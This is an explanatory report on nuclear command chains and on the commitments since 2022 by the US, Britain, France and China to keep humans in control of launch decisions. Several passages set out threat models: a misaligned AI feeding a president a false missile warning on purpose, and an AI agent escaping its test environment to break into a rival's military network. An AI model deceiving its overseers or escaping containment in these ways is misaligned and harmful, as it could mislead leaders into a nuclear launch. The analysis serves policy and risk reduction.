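# International commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

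## How a nuclear launch decision is made

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and since 2022 the main ones have said that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide whether to use them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements from all five nuclear powers that the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The US Congress has also written a version of this commitment into law. What such a promise prevents depends on how a launch decision is made and how much machines do before a person decides.

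In a launch chain, sensors detect something, analysts assess it, advisers present options, a leader decides, officers check that the order is genuine, and crews carry it out. Officials use the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the people, sensors, computers and links involved. More is publicly known about the American chain than about any other.

### From the first sensor to the president

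The first sign of an attack by long-range missiles would be heat from their rocket engines, which infrared satellites would detect almost at once, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists. Ground stations process the data and send it immediately to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to US Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders what they think they are seeing and how confident they are.

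Radar evidence comes later. Five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles, so they first detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) roughly ten minutes after launch. The delay matters because US practice calls for both kinds of evidence. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes the checks. Human analysts interpret the data and consider whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must both confirm the event before it counts as a viable threat. A conference of officials then weighs whatever else is known. These checks exist because warning systems have raised false alarms before. Knight-Boyle points out,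 though, that a president under enough time pressure could order a launch before any radar data arrived.

General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers on the emergency conference first try to confirm what is happening, then bring in more senior people, and add the president if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officer at the Pentagon center or the commander of Strategic Command would probably add the president immediately. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's chief military adviser, should also be on the line, but they might be unreachable, and the president does not have to listen to them.

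### From the decision to the crews

When the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the Pentagon center opens a separate, formal decision conference. The options come from the "Black Book", which a military aide carries near the president in a satchel known as the football. Planners prepare these options long in advance. They select targets based on the president's written guidance, match weapons to them and submit the plans for legal review. Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too dense to use in a hurry, so officials reduced it to a short list that a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can pick from the list, do nothing, or ask for a new option. Strategic Command can plan a new strike fairly quickly if it involves a few weapons, but not if it involves hundreds.

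The president then has to prove their identity. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of the nine nuclear-armed states, describe a brief exchange in which an officer reads out a challenge code and the president answers from a card, the "biscuit", reportedly with as little as two letters of the military alphabet. The card doesn't unlock the missiles. The Pentagon center next converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, a string of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes for the crews and the codes that unlock the missiles. Knight-Boyle writes that this message could go out one minute after the president gives the order.

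Crews receive the launch order within seconds and compare its codes with sealed codes from a safe. An ICBM squadron has fifty missiles and five crews of two officers each. Every crew enters the plan number into its launch computer, and at the set time both officers turn their keys. This counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles, so the squadron would still fire if three of the five crews refused. A submarine launch takes four officers. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

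### How long all this takes

A missile from Russia takes around thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* puts the time at two to three minutes at best.

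Radar confirmation uses up the first ten minutes of an incoming missile's thirty-minute flight. A 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019) put the time from a president's decision to Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. That leaves roughly thirteen minutes to assess the evidence, find the president, assemble the advisers, explain the options and choose one. A submarine missile with a fifteen-minute flight would leave about eight minutes for all of this, including detection.

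These numbers are approximate. Knight-Boyle says ICBMs would launch two minutes after the order and submarine missiles about fifteen minutes after it, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, gives two and twelve minutes. The published figures are not all independent, since several of Knight-Boyle's come from a single 2019 timeline by the analyst Bruce Blair. They also describe only one kind of crisis. Chambers and colleagues think the most likely occasion for American nuclear use is a response to an enemy's nuclear strike in a regional war. They expect that pressure would then build over hours or days, and that the president and advisers would alternate between assessing the situation and revising the options.

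### Sole authority and launch under attack

In the United States, only the president has launch authority, the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. A National Security Council document put this practice in writing in 1948. No adviser can veto an order. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Lewis and Tertrais collect conflicting testimony on whether the secretary of defense has to confirm that an order came from the president, but conclude that the secretary could not block it. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

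The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, separates cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. A president who called out of the blue would meet more resistance, because the military would have questions and time to ask them. The law is also less clear in that case. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* finds a strong argument that a president needs Congress's authorization before striking first at a threat that is not yet imminent, whereas a response to a nuclear attack needs none. A warning of incoming missiles therefore puts the president in the situation with the fewest questions and the least time to decide.

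The time pressure comes mainly from ICBMs, which sit in silos whose locations an enemy knows. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait. Launch under attack is the option to fire ICBMs after the enemy has launched its missiles but before those missiles land. This was barely workable when early radars gave fifteen minutes' notice, as the National Security Archive records, and became more practical with warning satellites in the early 1970s.

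Analysts disagree about whether the option pushes presidents toward launching. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina argue that American policy does steer the president toward a launch. Chambers and colleagues reply that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on launch under attack, and that losing a few silos would leave hundreds of ICBMs as well as the submarines. They argue that the pressure would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, by Dumbacher, also notes that a president may "ride out" an attack and answer later. All of this is true of the policy, but it is less reassuring about how a particular president would decide four minutes after being woken. Chambers and colleagues worry less about a launch in response to a nonexistent attack than about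 leaders misreading a real conflict because they have no time to understand it.

### Britain, France, Russia and China

The other four recognized nuclear powers also put a political leader at the top, but the other people involved differ. The details here come from Lewis and Tertrais and date from 2019. In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize use, and two officials, one military and one civilian, must be available to authenticate the order. Each submarine also carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister to its commander. The French president also decides alone, but a security chain separate from the military one, usually staffed by gendarmes, verifies the order as it is passed down. Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president, but the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorization, and outsiders do not know whether either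 could stop it. Russia also has Perimeter, a last-resort system for use if the leadership stops responding. China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, whose only civilian member is Xi Jinping, so the decision is probably his. China traditionally kept warheads and missiles apart, which slows any launch, but submarines on patrol cannot keep them apart.

### In, on and out of the loop

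The phrase "human in the loop", which turns up in most discussions of AI and nuclear weapons, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set the Pentagon's policy on these, and defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can pick and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 revision kept the definition almost unchanged, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the popular labels:

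- **Human in the loop:** the weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, while an operator watches and can halt it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human involvement.

For a nuclear launch, "in the loop" means that a person must choose and authorize the launch before it happens, while "on the loop" means that the system would launch by itself unless someone stopped it. The 2012 directive allowed on-the-loop weapons for defending ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and a nuclear attack also leaves little time to respond.

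By this standard, the president, the officers at the Pentagon and the crews with their keys all count as humans in the loop in the American chain. But the definition depends on who selects the target, so a president who picks from a list compiled by software, after a warning produced by software, is still fully in the loop. The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, such as warning and planning software.

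### Where the software is

Parts of the launch process have long been automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American early warning as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. At the end of the process, the crews' computers aim the missiles once someone has typed in the plan number. The steps in between still consist largely of people talking. Chambers and colleagues found in 2019 that in the scenarios with the least time, the president would learn the situation by voice or video conference, and that the Air Force was leading work on a tool to display it better. Such a tool would be decision support, which is software that gathers, sorts or summarizes information, or recommends options, and leaves the choice to a person.

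Dumbacher, who worked on the US commitment while in government, writes that most of the current modernization replaces analog equipment with digital and doesn't necessarily add machine learning. She names early warning, the integration of intelligence data, and nuclear planning as likely exceptions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* adds a use before the decision chain begins, which is predicting that an adversary is about to launch so that the United States can strike or sabotage the missiles on the ground. All of these uses come before the president's decision, so AI could take over much of the work in each while the president still made every launch decision personally.

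### Two paths to a launch

AI could therefore bring about a nuclear launch in two ways. On the direct path, an AI causes the launch because it holds launch authority or someone has delegated that authority to it. On the indirect path, people keep the authority, and the AI contributes by shaping what they see, what they believe or how long they have to think. The AI might be faulty, like a classifier that mistakes a sensor glitch for a missile. It might also be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

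For a machine to make the launch decision directly, a government would have to give it that authority. Governments have delegated the authority before, but only to people. From 1957 to 1968, American commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for a presidential decision or no way to reach the president. The fear that an attack might come before the leader could respond led to that arrangement, and it could also tempt a state to let a machine decide.

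AI could also affect a launch decision indirectly. Dumbacher calls inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system the key AI risk to nuclear forces. This information can come from outside the nuclear command, control and communications system, and she mentions deepfakes in the news that distort how leaders see a crisis.

Nuclear weapons are unusual among the dangers of AI because they already exist. An AI trying to kill millions of people with a new pathogen or a robot army would first have to get it made, and people might notice and intervene. The United States alone has nearly four thousand warheads, and some of its missiles can be fired within minutes of an order. An AI system able to set off these weapons would not have to build anything, and an error at the wrong moment could set them off even if the system was not trying to start a war.

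Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low, thanks to coded locks, sealed authenticators and keys that several people must turn together. These safeguards hinder an AI that tries to launch by itself, but they protect much less against one that misleads the president, because an order the president gives in response to a false warning is still genuine and would pass their checks.

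## The 2022 statements by the United States, Britain and France

Between June and October 2022, the United States, Britain and France made three public promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Britain made the first alone, the three countries made the second together, and the United States made the third alone. Governments and conferences have copied the joint wording ever since, so its scope is important.

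### The proposal behind the promises

The idea of a public promise goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to plan the US military's rapid adoption of AI (Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). The commission's final report came out in March 2021. Its chapter on autonomous weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommended that the United States publicly declare that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The commission wanted the Pentagon to include this declaration in its next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which each administration sets out its nuclear policy, and wanted Washington to press Russia and China for similar statements.

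A Pentagon handbook already required the president's explicit authorization for any nuclear use, so the commission was concerned with other countries' practice rather than America's. A state that suspects its rival of letting a machine launch missiles may fear a sudden attack and may build a similar system for itself. The commission admitted that nobody could verify a promise not to let machines launch missiles. It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side takes a dangerous step mainly because it expects the other to, and argued that a promise could still help if each side had some confidence in the other. It separately recommended research into ways of verifying limits on AI-enabled weapons, which could help build that confidence.

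It also conceded in an endnote that a government might automate its launches for another reason, that it trusts machines more than people to carry out the order. A promise from the United States would do little to change that. In the full version of the chapter, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence added that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make an equivalent commitment.

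In another endnote, the commission supported using AI for early warning, launch detection, and combining data from several sensors, which might weed out false alarms. The commission, which proposed the promise, therefore wanted to close the direct path to an AI-caused launch while adding more AI to the steps that make up the indirect path.

### Three promises in five months

The UK Government published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2022. In a short section on deterrence, it warned that AI could encourage escalation at machine speed, but suggested that better modeling and information could make miscalculation less likely. It promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same.

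The British statement is unusually frank in allowing for AI inside the nuclear systems, and it sets no limit on what the AI might do there. Its promise of "political" control seems to refer to the prime minister, at the top of the launch chain. The promise does not mention sensors, analysts, advisers or crews.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the joint promise about six weeks later in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper dated July 29 that they submitted to the NPT review conference in New York. Much of the paper concerns arms control, test bans and Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine. Its fifth paragraph lists nine measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In the seventh measure, the governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing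 sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. Two related measures next to it in the list are a deliberate process that gives leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do, and "persistent positive control" over the weapons to prevent accidents and unauthorized detonations.

The United States made its commitment in October, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The Pentagon promises that "in all cases" it will keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This promise ends a paragraph on why a mistaken launch is unlikely. The Pentagon argues there that U.S. missiles are not on hair-trigger alert, that its sensors can detect and characterize an attack with high confidence, and that in the most plausible scenarios the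 president would have time for full deliberation. It also restates the policy of not relying on launch under attack.

The phrase "in all cases" comes right after the remarks on launch under attack, so the promise must cover an emergency in which the president has only minutes to decide, as well as slower crises. The paragraph is about sensors and time to deliberate, so "informing" most naturally includes the warning systems.

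Neither the working paper nor the American sentence mentions AI, so nobody can escape the promise by arguing about whether a program counts as AI. An automatic trigger built from 1970s electronics would break it as clearly as a language model with launch codes. But the people who buy and build nuclear command software can't tell from the promise which programs it applies to. The three governments also described their promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were already keeping it, and none of them announced that it would remove or redesign anything.

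### What the joint sentence covers

Others copied the working paper's sentence, which is only about two dozen words long. It begins with "human control and involvement". A person who controls an action can decide whether it happens, while someone can be involved just by watching a screen or passing on a message. Because the governments joined the two terms with "and", involvement alone would not fulfil their promise.

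It is unclear what human control over a warning step means in practice. Suppose a program analyzes infrared data from satellites and reports a missile launch. An officer who can reject the report has some control over it, even without time to examine the underlying data or a second instrument to compare it with. The governments set no standard for how much this officer has to know or how long they must have. Involvement would be the easiest part of the commitment for an official to demonstrate, by showing that a person was present, but it may mean very little. The governments also promised only to "maintain" human control, which means keeping what they had in 2022, when machines already did much of the detecting and tracking.

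The phrase "all actions critical to" limits the commitment mainly through the word "critical", which the working paper does not define. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations, so each government decides for itself which actions are critical. Reporting incoming missiles surely is. It is less clear whether the word covers software that discards sensor readings as noise before an analyst sees them, a program that selects intelligence reports for a president's morning briefing, or a model that helps planners compare targets months before any crisis. A government could reasonably call all of these routine support. But an error in any of them could change what the president believes or which options the president is given, and people may only find out that an action was critical after it has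 gone wrong.

The most ambitious words are "informing and executing". Informing a decision covers the warning, assessment and advice that come before the leader chooses, and executing it covers authenticating the order, sending it and turning the keys. The 2021 commission had asked only for a promise about authorization, so the three governments went considerably further than it proposed, and their sentence applies to the indirect path.

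However, the promise requires a person on that path and still allows AI there. Imagine that a program which combines satellite and radar data wrongly reports forty incoming missiles with high confidence. An analyst approves the report, a general passes it on, and the president orders a strike. A person was involved in every critical action and could have said no, so the government could claim to have kept its promise. It could claim the same if the program was misaligned and produced the false report on purpose. The promise provides people who might catch the error, which has some value, but how much depends on whether they have enough time and independent evidence.

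Read literally, the sentence also leaves out the decision itself, covering only the actions that inform it and the actions that execute it. The governments presumably took it for granted that a human decides. They wrote of "sovereign decisions", which are decisions by a state, and did not say which person makes them. This may be because three countries with different procedures needed a single sentence, and Britain and France may also have wanted to stress that their decisions are their own. A lawyer could argue that a state might make the sovereign decision to hand its launch authority to a machine in advance. I don't think this would convince anyone, since the machine would then be executing the decision without human control.

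The posture review leaves less room for this because it refers to "decisions by the President". It also replaces "control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, describes that phrase as a simplified way of relating people to automated processes, one that generally conveys some direct human involvement. The Pentagon's stricter definition was written for weapons and fits the "informing" half of the promise poorly, because an officer who reads a radar report is not selecting a target.

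Officials and reporters have interpreted the joint sentence quite differently. Paul Dean, of the State Department's arms control bureau, told a 2024 press briefing, reported by Nordot, that the United States would "never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI" and had said so publicly with Britain and France. His account covers the decision itself but leaves out the actions that inform it. When the same wording appeared in an American declaration in 2023, DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described it as a call to keep AI from "any involvement in nuclear weapons employment", which is far more than the wording requires. Alexandra Bell, then a deputy assistant secretary of state, was closer to the text. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, quotes her concern in March 2023 about states using AI "in an irresponsible manner"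 to "inform or support nuclear operations", which implies that AI could also be used responsibly for these purposes.

### The sentence after 2022

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The State Department proposed a political declaration on military AI there that other countries could join. It consisted of twelve sets of non-binding practices, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. The sentence on nuclear weapons is second in the list in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Its wording matched the working paper's, except that "States should" replaced "we will".

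No other country publicly joined. In November the United States released a revised declaration, which this time 32 states had endorsed by November 1. Later that month, Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 45 states had endorsed it, including Britain and France but not China.

The revised declaration omits the nuclear sentence. None of its ten measures, which Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, mentions nuclear weapons. Steene helped develop the declaration, but the commentary gives no reason for the omission. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), confirms that the nuclear norms "were removed from the original version" and urges Washington to build a consensus on them. The order of events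 suggests that the sentence made it harder to recruit signatories. It may also have seemed out of place in a text meant mostly for countries without nuclear weapons.

Some of the remaining text is arguably more useful on the indirect path than the sentence that was removed. Under one measure, states should train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Under others, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and there should be safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks explain that the declaration covers decision support and the fusion of intelligence data as well as weapons, and it contains no exemption for nuclear systems. These measures are only recommendations, but they concern the conditions under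 which a human in the loop can be useful.

The nuclear sentence reappeared in the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. Nearly 100 countries took part, Fortune (2024) reported, but China did not sign the blueprint. Nearly 60 countries endorsed it, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. They included the United States, Britain and France, as well as Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but is outside the NPT. The blueprint repeats the working paper's words about informing and executing decisions, but the commitment had weakened again. Dozens of governments agreed that human control was "especially crucial", whereas the three governments had promised in 2022 to maintain it. The White House also reused the American wording in an October 2024 rule for federal agencies.

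### How binding the promises are

None of the three promises of 2022 is a treaty or a law. States submit working papers for a conference to consider, and the other members did not have to accept this one. The three governments offered its nine measures as elements that the conference could endorse. The UK Government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), issued as the conference opened, describes the paper as illustrating how the three governments would carry out a pledge from January 2022. In that pledge, the leaders of all five recognized nuclear powers affirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought".

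Wan reports in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the conference closed without an agreed final document, which its president attributed to Russia's position. Williams found that the draft mentioned technology twenty-seven times, but only once in connection with the effect of emerging technologies on nuclear risk. That passage would have committed the nuclear powers to understand and minimize the vulnerabilities that such technologies create. Even an agreed final document might not have made the promise legally binding, because NPT members still disagree about whether the commitments they adopted by consensus in 2000 and 2010 have legal force. The working paper therefore binds its three sponsors only politically, and it has no procedure for checking compliance or for withdrawing.

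A posture review has a firmer basis in one respect, because US law requires the Pentagon to produce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023). But each administration sets the policy in it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things Everyone Should Know About the Nuclear Posture Review* calls the review a president's main chance to shape nuclear policy. The 2022 review replaced the 2018 one and canceled a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile that the Navy had begun to study in 2019. A later administration could drop the promise to keep a human in the loop just as easily, although Congress has since put a version of the principle into law.

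The British strategy is also a policy document, with a refresh planned after two years. The Conservative government that published it has left office, but Lord Coaker, a defence minister in the Labour government, has since reaffirmed human political control of nuclear weapons in answer to a question in Parliament, the UK Defence Journal reported. He confirmed that research on AI was continuing, but declined to discuss nuclear command and control in detail. Such secrecy is long-standing British policy, so outsiders cannot tell what role AI has in the steps below the prime minister.

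The commitments have so far outlasted the governments that made them. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, France recalled the 2022 commitment in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy it inherited from Joe Biden in its own report in May 2026. The Arms Control Association, which describes both reports, cites no British equivalent from that year. The three governments have been less willing to let others develop the principle, and all voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

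The Trump administration also dropped the phrase "all actions critical to" from the promise. Its version retains a human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing the President's decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use. The change could be read as strengthening the promise, because officials can no longer exempt a program by calling it non-critical, or as weakening it, because one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might now be enough. The administration did not need anyone's agreement to make the change, and it can also decide which reading to follow.

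## What the United States and China have agreed since 2024

China did not sign the Seoul blueprint of September 2024, which repeated the 2022 wording about informing and executing nuclear decisions. On November 16, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and agreed on a much shorter sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Since then the two governments have promised a dialogue on AI and a channel for emergencies, and an American official has described a broader agreement about military operations. Of these, only the Lima sentence addresses the issue in wording both governments have published.

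### How the Lima statement came about

In unofficial talks in 2021, Chinese participants had been hesitant about promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. There seemed to be progress in November 2023, when officials from the two countries met to discuss nuclear arms control and Biden and Xi held a summit at Woodside, California. The *South China Morning Post* had reported before the summit that the leaders would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they agreed only to hold talks about AI.

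China chose not to continue the nuclear talks after the November meeting because it was unhappy about American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It had also long objected to negotiating over an arsenal much smaller than the American and Russian ones. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each. A country with fewer weapons has more reason to hide how it would use them, and if it makes a promise about nuclear command, other countries may ask how that command works.

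In early May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department said that Washington would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the American one on human control of nuclear launch decisions. On May 14, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology sector. They issued no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

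The United States and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly, which the White House mentioned in its account of the Lima meeting. So they were still willing to discuss AI, even though China had stopped meeting about nuclear arms control. It probably helped that the nuclear sentence came up in a conversation about AI. China did not have to reveal anything about its weapons or accept a limit on their number.

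### What the sentence covers

The American readout, or official summary, of the meeting says Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's readout contained the same commitment, so neither government can later dismiss it as the other's version of a private conversation.

The Lima sentence covers only the leader's choice, whereas the 2022 joint promise covers only the steps that inform and execute it. If faulty software convinced Xi that an American attack was under way and he ordered a strike, China would have kept to the Lima sentence, because a human would still have controlled the decision. The same is true for an American president, except that the United States also made its own promise in 2022 about the warning step.

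Nothing suggests that either government meant the sentence as a demand for reliable warning systems. It would be one if a leader given false information by a machine did not count as being in control, which is a reasonable view of control.

The wording is also mild. Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control, which is slightly weaker than promising to maintain it. Like the three Western governments in 2022, they did not use the phrase "in the loop". A government might therefore claim that a system that launches unless a person stops it is still under human control. That reading would be strained, because the machine would have made the decision, but the two countries have not agreed on a definition that excludes it.

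Some news reports made the agreement sound stronger than it was. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* described it as a deal not to turn over control of nuclear weapons to AI programs. Such control could include choosing targets or passing launch orders to the crews, which the Lima sentence doesn't mention.

According to the White House readout, the leaders also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". This language covers warning systems and planning software, but it sets no standard for what counts as prudent. A government could carefully consider the risks of an AI warning system and still install it.

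### A place to start

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the sentence on human control reflected the fact that two nuclear powers were also the leaders in AI, not a concern that either was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. Free Malaysia Today quotes him as calling human control over the decision a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start". He also thought the sentence showed that the two countries could manage risks together while they competed.

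The statement was therefore meant for a later time, when machines might be good enough for someone to propose letting them launch nuclear weapons. A system is easier to rule out before anyone has built it, because there is no program to cancel and no agency to defend it. But as a starting point, the statement would be useful only if someone followed it up, and Biden had about two months left in office. His aides were also urging the incoming Trump administration to keep the export controls on advanced chips that Xi had criticized at the start of the meeting, MPR News reported.

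In November 2025, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. It restated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its view that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals before anyone else does. It also described AI, outer space and cyberspace as new fields of security that need international rules.

Whether the no-first-use promise makes AI less dangerous in Chinese hands depends on what counts as having been attacked. A country that waits until it has been attacked doesn't need to act on an uncertain warning. But if Chinese leaders were willing to retaliate before the first warhead landed, a false report could lead them to use nuclear weapons first while believing they were retaliating. The promise limits when China may launch, and the Lima sentence requires a person to decide, but a person relying on faulty software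 could satisfy both.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced trade arrangements and an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The Washington meeting did the most to organize this communication. The White House published its account, the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on September 25. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred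 name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't limit it to systems smarter than people. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, although the English version of China's official readout of the Shenzhen meeting still called the technology "artificial intelligence".

The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on it with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

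The channel could still reduce nuclear risk in a way that the Lima sentence cannot. If an American AI agent left its test environment and broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese officers might take this for the first move of an attack, since an attacker would want to disable their command system before firing. A quick call from Washington explaining that the agent was acting on its own could prevent this misunderstanding. Keeping humans in control of the launch decision would do little to block this indirect path from a misaligned AI to a nuclear launch.

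For the call to work, though, the Chinese would have to believe the American explanation. A government preparing an attack would also have reason to blame its software. The Americans would need to offer evidence, such as logs or the agent's instructions, which they might not want to share with a rival. They would also have to notice the problem before the Chinese did, or soon afterwards. A false missile warning would leave even less time, because people on both ends would have to reach the leaders and settle the question in the few minutes before a president had to decide.

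CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, separately from the AI safety channel, the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI failure in a warning system would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, so the two projects ought to be connected. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

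China's account of the talks was more general. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported Xi as saying that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control". Xi had said much the same in his opening remarks. The principle is broad enough to cover both nuclear weapons and self-driving cars, and it does not indicate what control would require for either.

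ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts doubted much more would follow soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Vladimir Putin then joined them for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had listed results that would make the meeting productive, including a commitment by all three to human control over nuclear use, with senior-level talks on AI and nuclear risk.

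The presidents of China, Russia and the United States did not mention AI or human control in their joint declaration, published by China's official news agency (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

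China's readout of the separate meeting between Xi and Trump discusses AI but doesn't mention nuclear weapons or military uses of AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The official texts from Shenzhen therefore address nuclear weapons and AI only separately.

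The claim of a more specific agreement between the leaders comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

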